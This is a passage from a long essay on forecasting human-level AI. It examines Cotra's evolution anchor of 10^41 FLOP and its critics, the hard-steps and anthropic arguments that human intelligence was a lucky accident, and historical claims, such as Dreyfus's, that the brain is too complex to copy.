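The first is the time since animals split from other complex life, roughly 600 million years ago. (This is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of two is negligible here.) The other two describe nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Cotra's sources estimate that there are between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra estimated that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s.

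Almost all of the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from tiny animals with hardly any brain, because there are so many of them. Cotra put the human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as much as 100 billion nematodes. Today's seven billion people add up to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. But there have been billions of people for only a couple of centuries. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of at most ten million people before farming, the human total falls to 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes'. Over the roughly 300,000 years of our species' existence, that comes to 10³⁵ FLOP, or one millionth of the evolution anchor.

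Most of those worms were not our ancestors, either. The human and nematode lines separated more than 500 million years ago, and computation by nematodes since then has contributed little to the search that led to people. Cotra used the worm to represent the average ancestor, which she assumed was tiny. Repeating only the human line would take much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. But an observer 500 million years ago could not have known which line would lead to human intelligence, so a fair repeat might have to include many of the others.

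The two estimates are closer than they seem. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range comes to a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's total is just below the bottom of that range, even though they mostly counted insects and she counted worms. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because it depends on choosing their neuron model that needs the least computing. With the more realistic electrical model, their total would be about a million times larger than hers.

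Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as a rough figure, and her distribution spreads over many orders of magnitude and leans towards lower values. She also thought engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways. Animal populations grow as large as their surroundings allow, which is probably far larger than necessary for an efficient search, and survival is a noisy test of an animal's abilities.

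She nevertheless left the middle of the distribution at 10⁴¹, partly because she might have missed some computation, such as that for the forerunners of neurons or for simulating DNA in animals with very small nervous systems. Leaving the figure alone felt like "an easy fudge" to make up for this. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and gave it a weight of 10%. She kept another 10% for the possibility that even more computation would be needed.

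### Objections to the total

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected other people's objections and tried to quantify each one.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so repeating evolution on a computer also requires simulating something for the animals to sense. Sempere's examples were the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years of Minecraft would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a billion years of the atmosphere 4 × 10²⁹, both negligible compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹.

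Those figures are too reassuring, because they include only one copy of the game for the entire planet. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals needed its own copy, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the brains would be a negligible part of it. The surroundings and the brains would take equal amounts of computation if the surroundings took 10,000 FLOP/s per animal, the same as a worm's nervous system. A worm that responds to a few chemicals, touch and temperature might need less than that for its surroundings. An animal that sees in three dimensions would need far more, but such animals are much rarer. Sempere's objection could therefore add almost nothing to the total or several orders of magnitude.

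Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to narrow this estimate down and gave up. They had hoped to find the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve and then estimate how much computing it would take to simulate. They could choose a smaller planet, fewer species or coarser physics, but each choice replaced a fact about evolution with a guess about what would be enough for intelligence to evolve. The evolution anchor was attractive mainly because it depended on what had happened rather than on such guesses.

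Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's forecast, added that the simulated animals would need bodies, or at least senses and some means of acting. She thought simulating the environment could take up a significant share of the total computing, though she gave no figure. Given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect it to hold up progress.

A far larger estimate appears in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The argument is that evolution changes DNA, and an animal's neurons matter to its DNA only because they affect its chances of survival. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather, so there is no reason to count only neurons. The blogger therefore counted atoms, at one FLOP per second each:

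10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The post gives the figure as 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt took to be a typo. Even 10⁷⁰ would be too low for a real molecular simulation, which typically advances in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds and must calculate how the atoms affect one another.

The blogger is right that natural selection gives neurons no special status. But that doesn't mean an engineer has to simulate atoms, because an engineer can choose what to select for and leave out organs such as the gut. The blogger thought that repeating evolution was essentially impossible with current kinds of computer, but saw little reason to believe that anybody would need to do it.

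Lin's other objection concerns the range of designs evolution could try. Brains have complicated wiring that runs both forwards and backwards and changes during an animal's life, whereas the AI systems of 2020 had fixed designs. Lin suggested working out how many possible designs a search would have to cover and how much computing it would take to search them all, but did not attempt a figure.

Adding more computation to the estimate for this search would partly double-count it, because every animal in Cotra's total was also one of evolution's trials of a brain design. The objection is stronger as a warning that engineers might search the wrong set of designs. If none of the designs they allowed could support human-level intelligence, neither 10⁴¹ nor 10⁶⁰ FLOP would be enough.

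Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, thought the evolution anchor deserved less attention because evolutionary algorithms are much less efficient than the methods engineers use, such as gradient descent. He kept the estimate of 10⁴¹ but would have cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. He was right to adjust the weight instead of the estimate, because the efficiency of gradient descent affects how much computing engineers need, not how much animals did. The exact figure of 3% is a matter of judgement.

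All these estimates assume that repeating evolution once would be enough. If human intelligence was a lucky accident, it might take many attempts, and the researcher Ege Erdil suggested raising the estimates by up to six orders of magnitude to account for this.

### Estimates from energy

Erdil also tried to avoid counting animals altogether. Computation uses energy, and scientists know fairly well how much energy reaches the Earth. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

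E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of space, this is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for 10⁴⁷ erasures.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil then lowered the figure in four steps. One FLOP probably took between 100 and 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude. Physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, which removes another four or five. Most of the energy did not contribute to evolution, which removes two or three more, and the Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than space, which removes a further two. This leaves between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil used 10³⁶, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

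The 10⁴⁵ ceiling is more cautious than Cotra's because it includes information processing outside the brain. But it limits only what could have happened on Earth, and simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, so it does not settle Sempere's objection about the environment. For example, boiling a pan of water takes about a kilowatt, but no supercomputer could follow all its molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same general point about simulation.

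Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of real organisms. They reasoned that a joule used by a human being does more computing than the average joule of sunlight, since most sunlight processes no information. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. Their best guesses were much lower, at about 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

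The brain's efficiency can't explain such low figures by itself. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years would support 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. To reach 10⁴⁰, Ahuja and Schmidt must have reduced the total by a further six or seven orders of magnitude, presumably to exclude energy that never went into processing information. Those reductions affect the estimate much more than the choice between brain and body does.

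Even taken at face value, the new upper bounds barely change the forecast. Going from 10⁴¹ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ is a factor of five, which hardware progress would cover in less than five years at the pace Shulman and Bostrom quoted. Ahuja and Schmidt also doubted the whole procedure, saying it "might be fundamentally flawed". Published estimates of the human brain's computing power alone differ by more than nine orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether FLOP are a sensible unit for measuring what evolution did.

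### What the figure can bound

Taken by itself, the evolution anchor implies that training transformative AI would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, and some people read the figure as the amount to expect. This assumes that engineers' methods will be about as inefficient as natural selection. Cotra thought that unlikely, and the efficiency of gradient descent makes it even less likely.

People more often use the figure as an upper bound. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers should need no more, however little they understand about intelligence. Cotra gave a probability of about 90% that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. She could see a case for 75% but not for 50% or below. But the historical argument for the bound is reliable only to the extent that the estimate includes everything evolution used, and Cotra's total leaves out the environment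 and any luck.

A more careful version is that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough if providing a suitable environment took no extra computing. This is nearly true for text, computer code and many mathematical problems, which take very little computing to supply compared with running a large model on them. But an engineer who trains a model on text is no longer repeating evolution, so evolution's success doesn't guarantee that the engineer will succeed. The guarantee is strongest for a close copy of the natural world, but that environment would also take the most computing to provide. For this reason 10⁴¹ is at best a soft upper bound, and confidence in it has to come partly from what AI systems can already do.

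These estimates don't set a minimum for the computing that human-level AI requires. Someone who argues that human-level AI must be far away because evolution needed 10⁴¹ FLOP is treating that figure as the amount AI should be expected to need, even if the case for it supports only an upper bound. This mistake is easier to miss when the estimate includes the environment. If repeating evolution would really take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, then evolution gives engineers less assurance that they will succeed, but the smallest amount of computing needed to build a mind stays the same.

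The largest training runs are far below these totals. When Epoch AI summarised Cotra's forecast in May 2022, Google's language model PaLM had taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies now rarely publish such figures, but the computation used in leading training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2026 took between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 13 or 14 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

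The worms in Cotra's estimate would do as much computing as GPT-4's training in about two seconds, and as much as one of the largest training runs of 2026 in 2 to 17 minutes. She had made a similar comparison for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took less than a second of evolution's computing, so on the evolution anchor it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Systems trained on a few minutes' worth of evolution's computing now write software that would take a skilled person a day or more. 10⁴¹ FLOP was far too high an estimate of the computing needed for such abilities.

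A defender can reply that Cotra's anchor concerned some critical ability that evolution spent a very long time improving, such as learning new skills from very little experience. Current systems also learned from text by people who already had that ability. So despite the comparison, matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks may still take much more computation. The gap of 13 or 14 orders of magnitude doesn't show how much more, because it is the distance to a rough upper limit, and human-level AI could require any amount below that limit.

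## The argument that human intelligence was a lucky accident

The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate is for one run of evolution on one planet, which produced humans. Nobody knows how often such a run would produce intelligent life. Anyone able to ask how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it does so on only one planet in a trillion. The existence of humans therefore doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

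The claim that human intelligence was a lucky accident weakens the optimistic argument, made by the philosopher David Chalmers among others, that engineers should soon manage what blind evolution managed. Some also use the claim to forecast that human-level AI is probably far away, because engineers will need the same extraordinary luck that evolution needed. The biological claim is enough for the objection, but the forecast also assumes that engineers face the same improbable steps.

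The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the biological case in "The Non-Prevalence of Humanoids" (1964), which attacked the search for life elsewhere. He argued that evolution has no tendency towards intelligence and that every species is the product of a long chain of particular events. He thought the chance of anything resembling a human being was minimal, even on a planet much like Earth. The biologist Ernst Mayr later added that of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one evolved high intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that if enough different paths lead to intelligence, the total chance can be high even though each path is very unlikely, as Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues recount in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021).

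Counting species is weak evidence that human intelligence was a lucky accident. Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, calls human intelligence a one-in-a-billion event because one species in more than a billion achieved it. But that is a rate per species, and if each species had an independent one-in-a-billion chance, a planet with a billion species would produce at least one intelligent species about 63% of the time.

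### What the timing suggests

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce humans, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. It is odd that these times are so close, because one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics.

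Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like Earth. If it needed far less time than the Sun allows, people should have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if it needed about the same time. If it needed far longer, most such planets would never produce one, and the few that did would tend to do so late in the time available. Carter concluded that this last case was the most likely, and that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare.

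He then modelled evolution as a series of steps, of which only the hard ones matter. A hard step is a transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that step i has a constant chance λᵢ per unit of time once the previous step is complete. Its waiting time t then has the probability density

λᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

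For a very hard step, λᵢt stays close to zero throughout the habitable window T, so the exponential stays close to 1 and the density is roughly the constant λᵢ. If such a step happens within the window, it is about as likely to take a short time as a long one, provided there is enough time left for the other steps.

A whole history with waiting times t₁ to tₙ therefore has a density of about λ₁λ₂…λₙ, whatever the individual times, as long as they add up to less than T. Adding up all these histories gives the chance of finishing in time:

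P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ Tⁿ / n!

Observers exist only where every step succeeded, so the density has to be divided by P. The λs cancel and leave n!/Tⁿ. This is also the density for n points dropped at random on a line of length T and then put in order. On average, such points cut the line into n + 1 equal pieces, which gives

expected gap between steps = expected time left at the end = T/(n + 1)

The answer no longer depends on how difficult the steps are. If a planet completed one step that would normally take 100 billion years and another that would normally take 100 trillion, the two would look the same in its fossil record.

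The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. For the rare burglars who open all five within the hour, the two easiest locks take about their usual time. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours remain. Making the last lock a million times harder would hardly change these times, but it would make successful burglars much rarer. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the mathematician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths, in which several possible steps compete to happen first.

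If Earth's habitable window is 5.5 billion years long and about 1 billion years remain, setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. This estimate is loose because individual gaps vary a lot. With n hard steps in a window of length T, the chance of having at least L years left is (1 − L/T)ⁿ. For seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, this is 21%, which is low but not absurd. With a single hard step, the chance of having a billion years or less left is about 18%.

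Carter first estimated only one or two steps, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". The low number surprised him, since the fossil record seemed to contain many important advances, and he noted that it would be higher if an unforeseen change in climate ended habitability sooner. Climate researchers later cut the expected remaining time to about a billion years, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Others have favoured four steps, and one analysis found that as many as 12 would fit.

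### Rare accidents or slow oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's calculation. They chose up to four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how likely each one was. They first assumed that a transition's expected waiting time was equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from a few minutes (the time a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10¹⁹ years. These assumptions gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1% chance of completing all four transitions. After they took the dates into account, that probability fell to between 0.03% and 0.3%, depending on which fossil dates they used.

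The dates rule out very fast transitions, because a step that normally takes a million years would not have taken a billion. They can't rule out very slow ones. As with the hard locks in Hanson's burglar example, a very slow transition that happened in time would show similar dates however slow it normally is. The extreme improbabilities in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' results therefore come largely from the range of waiting times they assumed. In their three-step version, they would have had to cap the expected wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider that cap unrealistically low, but no experiment has shown that it is.

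*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, each transition was fairly likely once the environment allowed it, and the environment changed slowly. Oxygen is the clearest case. People can live permanently only where there is more than about half as much oxygen as in today's air at sea level, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. Mills and colleagues, who study Earth's history and other planets, thus offer a reason why intelligent life could have been greatly delayed, which Carter had found hard to think of.

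They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. An early innovation may have appeared several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without a recognisable trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, so a similar lineage that arose a billion years earlier might have left no sign. The first lineage to make an innovation can also prevent others from repeating it by filling the available habitats or changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

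Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any particular transition might have waited for the right conditions, but objects that it would then be a coincidence that the gaps between transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. He also thinks some very improbable step is needed to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the later transitions were impossible until oxygen rose. This made fast rates more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. This result also depends on the very wide range of rates they started with.

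The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The five transitions that Mills and colleagues examine are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five hard steps scattered at random over 5.5 billion years would typically give gaps with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion, so the actual spacing is more regular than the model predicts. Researchers have also used even spacing as a test of which transitions belong on the list, which makes the pattern less impressive. The dispute is unresolved. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets, which astronomers may be able to check.

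### From luck to AI

Shulman and Bostrom applied the problem to AI by comparing two extreme possibilities. In "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, evolution can reach them by small improvements, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level minds. In "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are rare, small improvements don't lead to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level minds. In both cases, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

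Whether our existence favours one of these depends on how people should reason from the fact that they are observers, which is disputed. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, they should favour theories under which more observers exist.

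Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows this wakes up in one of the rooms and later learns that it is among the first ten. The two approaches give these probabilities for heads:

| Approach | Before learning the room | After learning it is among the first ten |
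| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

With SSA alone, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. SIA favours the theory that intelligence is easy to evolve by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that theory implies that many more people in our position exist. Even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would outweigh it. The late arrival of humans and the apparent absence of aliens limit how easily intelligence could evolve under SIA, but they don't make Hard Intelligence probable again.

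SIA therefore strongly supports the optimistic argument, but it proves too much. Under SIA, anyone who gives any credence to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that there are. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, calls the resulting case for easy intelligence "almost an a priori argument", one that hardly depends on the data. A forecaster who doesn't want to base a date for AI on an unsettled question in philosophy needs biological evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

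Clever animals outside the human line are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because people would exist whether or not those animals were clever. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The ancestors of elephants separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and one review ranks elephants with the non-human great apes.

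These animals make it unlikely that evolving a fairly clever brain from a simple nervous system requires extraordinary luck. But luck could still have mattered at two points. First, the worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes similarly evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor. Second, the step from clever animals to people may have required luck. No other species has made that step, although humans may have prevented it by filling the niche first.

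Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing that there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were five hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that any of the other four fell within those 6 million years is only about 0.5%. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found an exception. If disasters can undo earlier steps, histories in which every step is completed may contain hard steps in quick succession.

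The evolution of animal brains probably did not involve many hard steps, even if it had to wait for oxygen. Humans appeared about 0.4 billion years after oxygen reached suitable levels, in a habitable period that will last about 1.4 billion years. One hard step would be completed that early 29% of the time, but four would be completed that early less than 1% of the time.

### What luck would add to the cost

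Ege Erdil allows up to six orders of magnitude for failed attempts, which would raise the 10⁴¹ FLOP figure to as much as 10⁴⁷. The formula for P shows how an allowance that large could arise. With four hard steps, each with an expected wait ten times as long as the habitable window, the chance of success is 0.1⁴/24, or about one in 240,000. That adds between five and six orders of magnitude. If each expected wait were 100 times the window, the allowance would be more than nine orders. The fossil record would look the same in both cases, so the timing of evolution can't confirm Erdil's six orders, which are a judgement about how lucky Earth was.

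Much of this luck would be irrelevant to building AI, which doesn't require producing life from chemicals, combining two simple cells into a complex one or evolving sexual reproduction. If only one of the four hard steps concerned brains, and it was expected to take ten times as long as the time available, forecasters would need to allow only a factor of ten for luck. The pessimistic forecast therefore depends on which steps required luck. Hard steps before the first neuron give no reason to expect AI to be far away, even if they make intelligent life extremely rare in the universe.

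Simpson and Carter were writing about life on other planets and made no forecast about AI. Miles does discuss AI, but he worries that systems built by imitating biology would lack human compassion, and he gives no date for their arrival. The luck argument has no clear track record as a forecast, so it has to be judged on the premise that links luck in human evolution to the difficulty of building AI.

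### Evidence from trained systems

Trained AI systems provide evidence about that premise that evolution can't. If AI research had failed, people would still have been here to observe the failure, so its successes are not subject to the selection effect that makes evolution's success hard to interpret.

Gradient descent has produced language models that can write software and help solve open mathematical problems. If every algorithm for such abilities were as rare as the Hard Intelligence hypothesis implies, engineers would have had practically no chance of finding one in a few decades. The hypothesis is therefore no longer tenable as a claim about how hard these abilities are to engineer.

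Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether early neurons might have some hidden design feature that engineers would struggle to reproduce. The units in an artificial neural network are far simpler than living neurons, yet they are enough for all the abilities just mentioned. Any such feature must therefore matter for something that these systems still can't do.

The results also weaken the idea that language is a barrier for engineers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that human language, which nests phrases inside other phrases, might have required a rare combination of genes, none of which was useful by itself. That may be right, but language models handle nested phrases well without anything corresponding to those genes, so a learner with enough human text doesn't need them.

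Simpson's view that humans were a fluke is compatible with the success of language models, because those models learned from human writing. Their success doesn't show how likely a population of apes, real or simulated, would be to invent language and reasoning without examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human examples, by playing against itself, but people had supplied the rules and a clear definition of winning.

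The evidence from timing and from clever animals also leaves open a narrower version of the luck argument. Some ability that AI still lacks, such as learning a new skill from very little experience, might depend on a single component that evolution found by a fluke and that no amount of text reveals. The evidence doesn't indicate how long engineers would take to find that component, because they can study working human brains, while evolution had no finished example to copy.

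Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could also get stuck on an inferior design. The first successful kind of nervous system may prevent better kinds from evolving because the animals that have it take over the available habitats. An early success in AI could likewise draw money and talent away from a design with more potential. However, people can switch designs more easily than evolution can.

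## The argument that the brain is too complex to copy

People who make the brain-complexity argument doubt that studying the human brain will help engineers much any time soon. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, joined by roughly 10¹⁴ connections, or synapses, and natural selection did not favor arrangements that are easy to understand. On this view, scientists will need generations to work out how the brain functions, and engineers won't be able to build human-level AI until then.

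This argument holds that brains are very hard to reverse-engineer, and that nobody can build human-level AI until somebody has done so. Reverse-engineering means working out from a finished object how it does what it does. An article in the magazine Skeptic argues that because neuroscience has no unifying theory, "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." That conclusion follows only if builders need such a theory.

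### Too big, too tangled, too human

In the early 1960s, Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, collected objections to thinking machines in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. One was that a computer with as many parts as the brain would be too large for the Empire State Building. For early hardware, this was an understatement. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had about 18,000 vacuum tubes in some 68 cubic metres. At that density, ten billion tubes, one for each neuron on the estimate of the time, would fill about 35 Empire State Buildings. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors and fits in a hand. A neuron does far more than a transistor, so the chip is not equivalent to a brain, but the objection depended on components staying roughly the size they were.

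Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought the brain's wiring was a bigger obstacle than its size. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He was one of the few people in this debate to give a timeframe, and his forecast came true.

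In 1961, Shannon also suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components carry out functions together and no single component has an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, but engineers built them as software on ordinary digital computers, without waiting for a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

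The psychologist Ulric Neisser raised a different objection in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963). He argued that human thinking develops through a long process of growth, never entirely loses its connection with emotion, and nearly always serves several motives at once. The programs of his day had none of these features. His claim that machines would not think as people do may still be right, because language models do not grow up as children do. But it provides little evidence about when machines will perform as well as people.

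### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case. His report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) attacked the optimistic argument that the brain works in separate on/off steps like a digital computer, so programmers only have to find the right steps. He called this the "biological assumption" when he expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A nerve impulse is all-or-nothing, but a neuron adds up incoming signals in a graded way before it fires, and the rate of firing may carry the information rather than any single impulse. Dreyfus concluded that the brain was more like an analogue device, which represents information with continuously varying quantities.

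He was right that the optimists could not simply assume the brain was digital. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. He considered this impractical because nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

That left programs that followed explicit rules, and Dreyfus thought these had almost reached their limit. Armer had written that if machines had an upper limit, there was no evidence that the machines of the day were near it. Dreyfus quoted this and disagreed. He sorted intelligent activities into four groups and judged how far digital computers could go in each.

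| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's judgement (1965) | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Word-by-word translation | Suitable | Computers did this early |
| Simple formal | Draughts, simple logic | Suitable | Computers surpassed people |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Suitable only to a small extent | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016, and have since helped prove major theorems |
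| Informal | Riddles, translation in context, varied patterns | Intractable | Neural networks do all of these |

Dreyfus's reasons for the last judgement were better than the judgement itself. In his example of betting on horses, a gambler mostly considers age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No programmer can list every fact that might matter. A program that checked them all would never finish, and one that ignored the unlisted facts would sometimes miss the decisive one. This was a serious problem for hand-written rules, and researchers never found a general solution within that approach. Modern systems largely avoid it because nobody has to list the relevant facts. Training adjusts the network to give weight to whatever helped in the examples.

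Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". The record is a little mixed, though. Dreyfus had expected search guided by hand-written rules to reach a limit, but IBM's Deep Blue won at chess mainly by using enormous amounts of it. Go fits his prediction better, since search programs without neural networks never got beyond strong amateur play.

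His general conclusion was much less accurate. He wrote that progress on informal tasks would have to await computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the little-understood brain was the only prototype. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time. Much of the report is more accurate if read that way, but Dreyfus also looked forward to "non-digital automata", and today's neural networks run on digital chips. These networks represent graded quantities as ordinary numbers, so the brain's analogue signals turned out to be no obstacle.

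Dreyfus had overlooked an approach between explicit rules and a physical simulation of the brain, which was to train a network of very simplified neurons on examples. He came close to it in *What Computers Can't Do*, where he observed that a digital computer can simulate a randomly connected neural net and that such a simulation is not the kind of rule-following program he was criticising. But he used the point only to argue that biology did not support his opponents.

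AI researchers mostly dismissed Dreyfus's arguments. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. (In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players.) By 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were writing about neural networks at length. They contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning. They were more sympathetic to the second but thought it still had a very long way to go, since a network might need something like a human body and culture to generalise as people do. Language models have since learned much of human culture from text, without having a body.

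### Waiting for a theory of the mind

Some sceptics thought AI was difficult for reasons other than the brain's complexity. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz published *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence* in 1986. John McCarthy's reply, *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), is about algorithms, and neither man's position requires understanding the brain first. McCarthy took Schwartz to believe that AI should advance by isolating sharply defined problems and solving them mathematically, and objected that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to solvable mathematical problems.

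Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain-research institute, thought scientists would have to understand human cognition before anyone could build human-level software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without that understanding. They also described a "complexity brake", which slows progress because the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. They expected people at the end of the century still to be wondering whether the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress accelerates out of control, was near.

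The neuroscientist David Linden made a similar argument that year in *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but insight into how it works was growing only linearly. He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of microscopic robots in the brain and of minds copied into computers. Both technologies depend on brain science, so Linden's argument is stronger against them than against AI in general.

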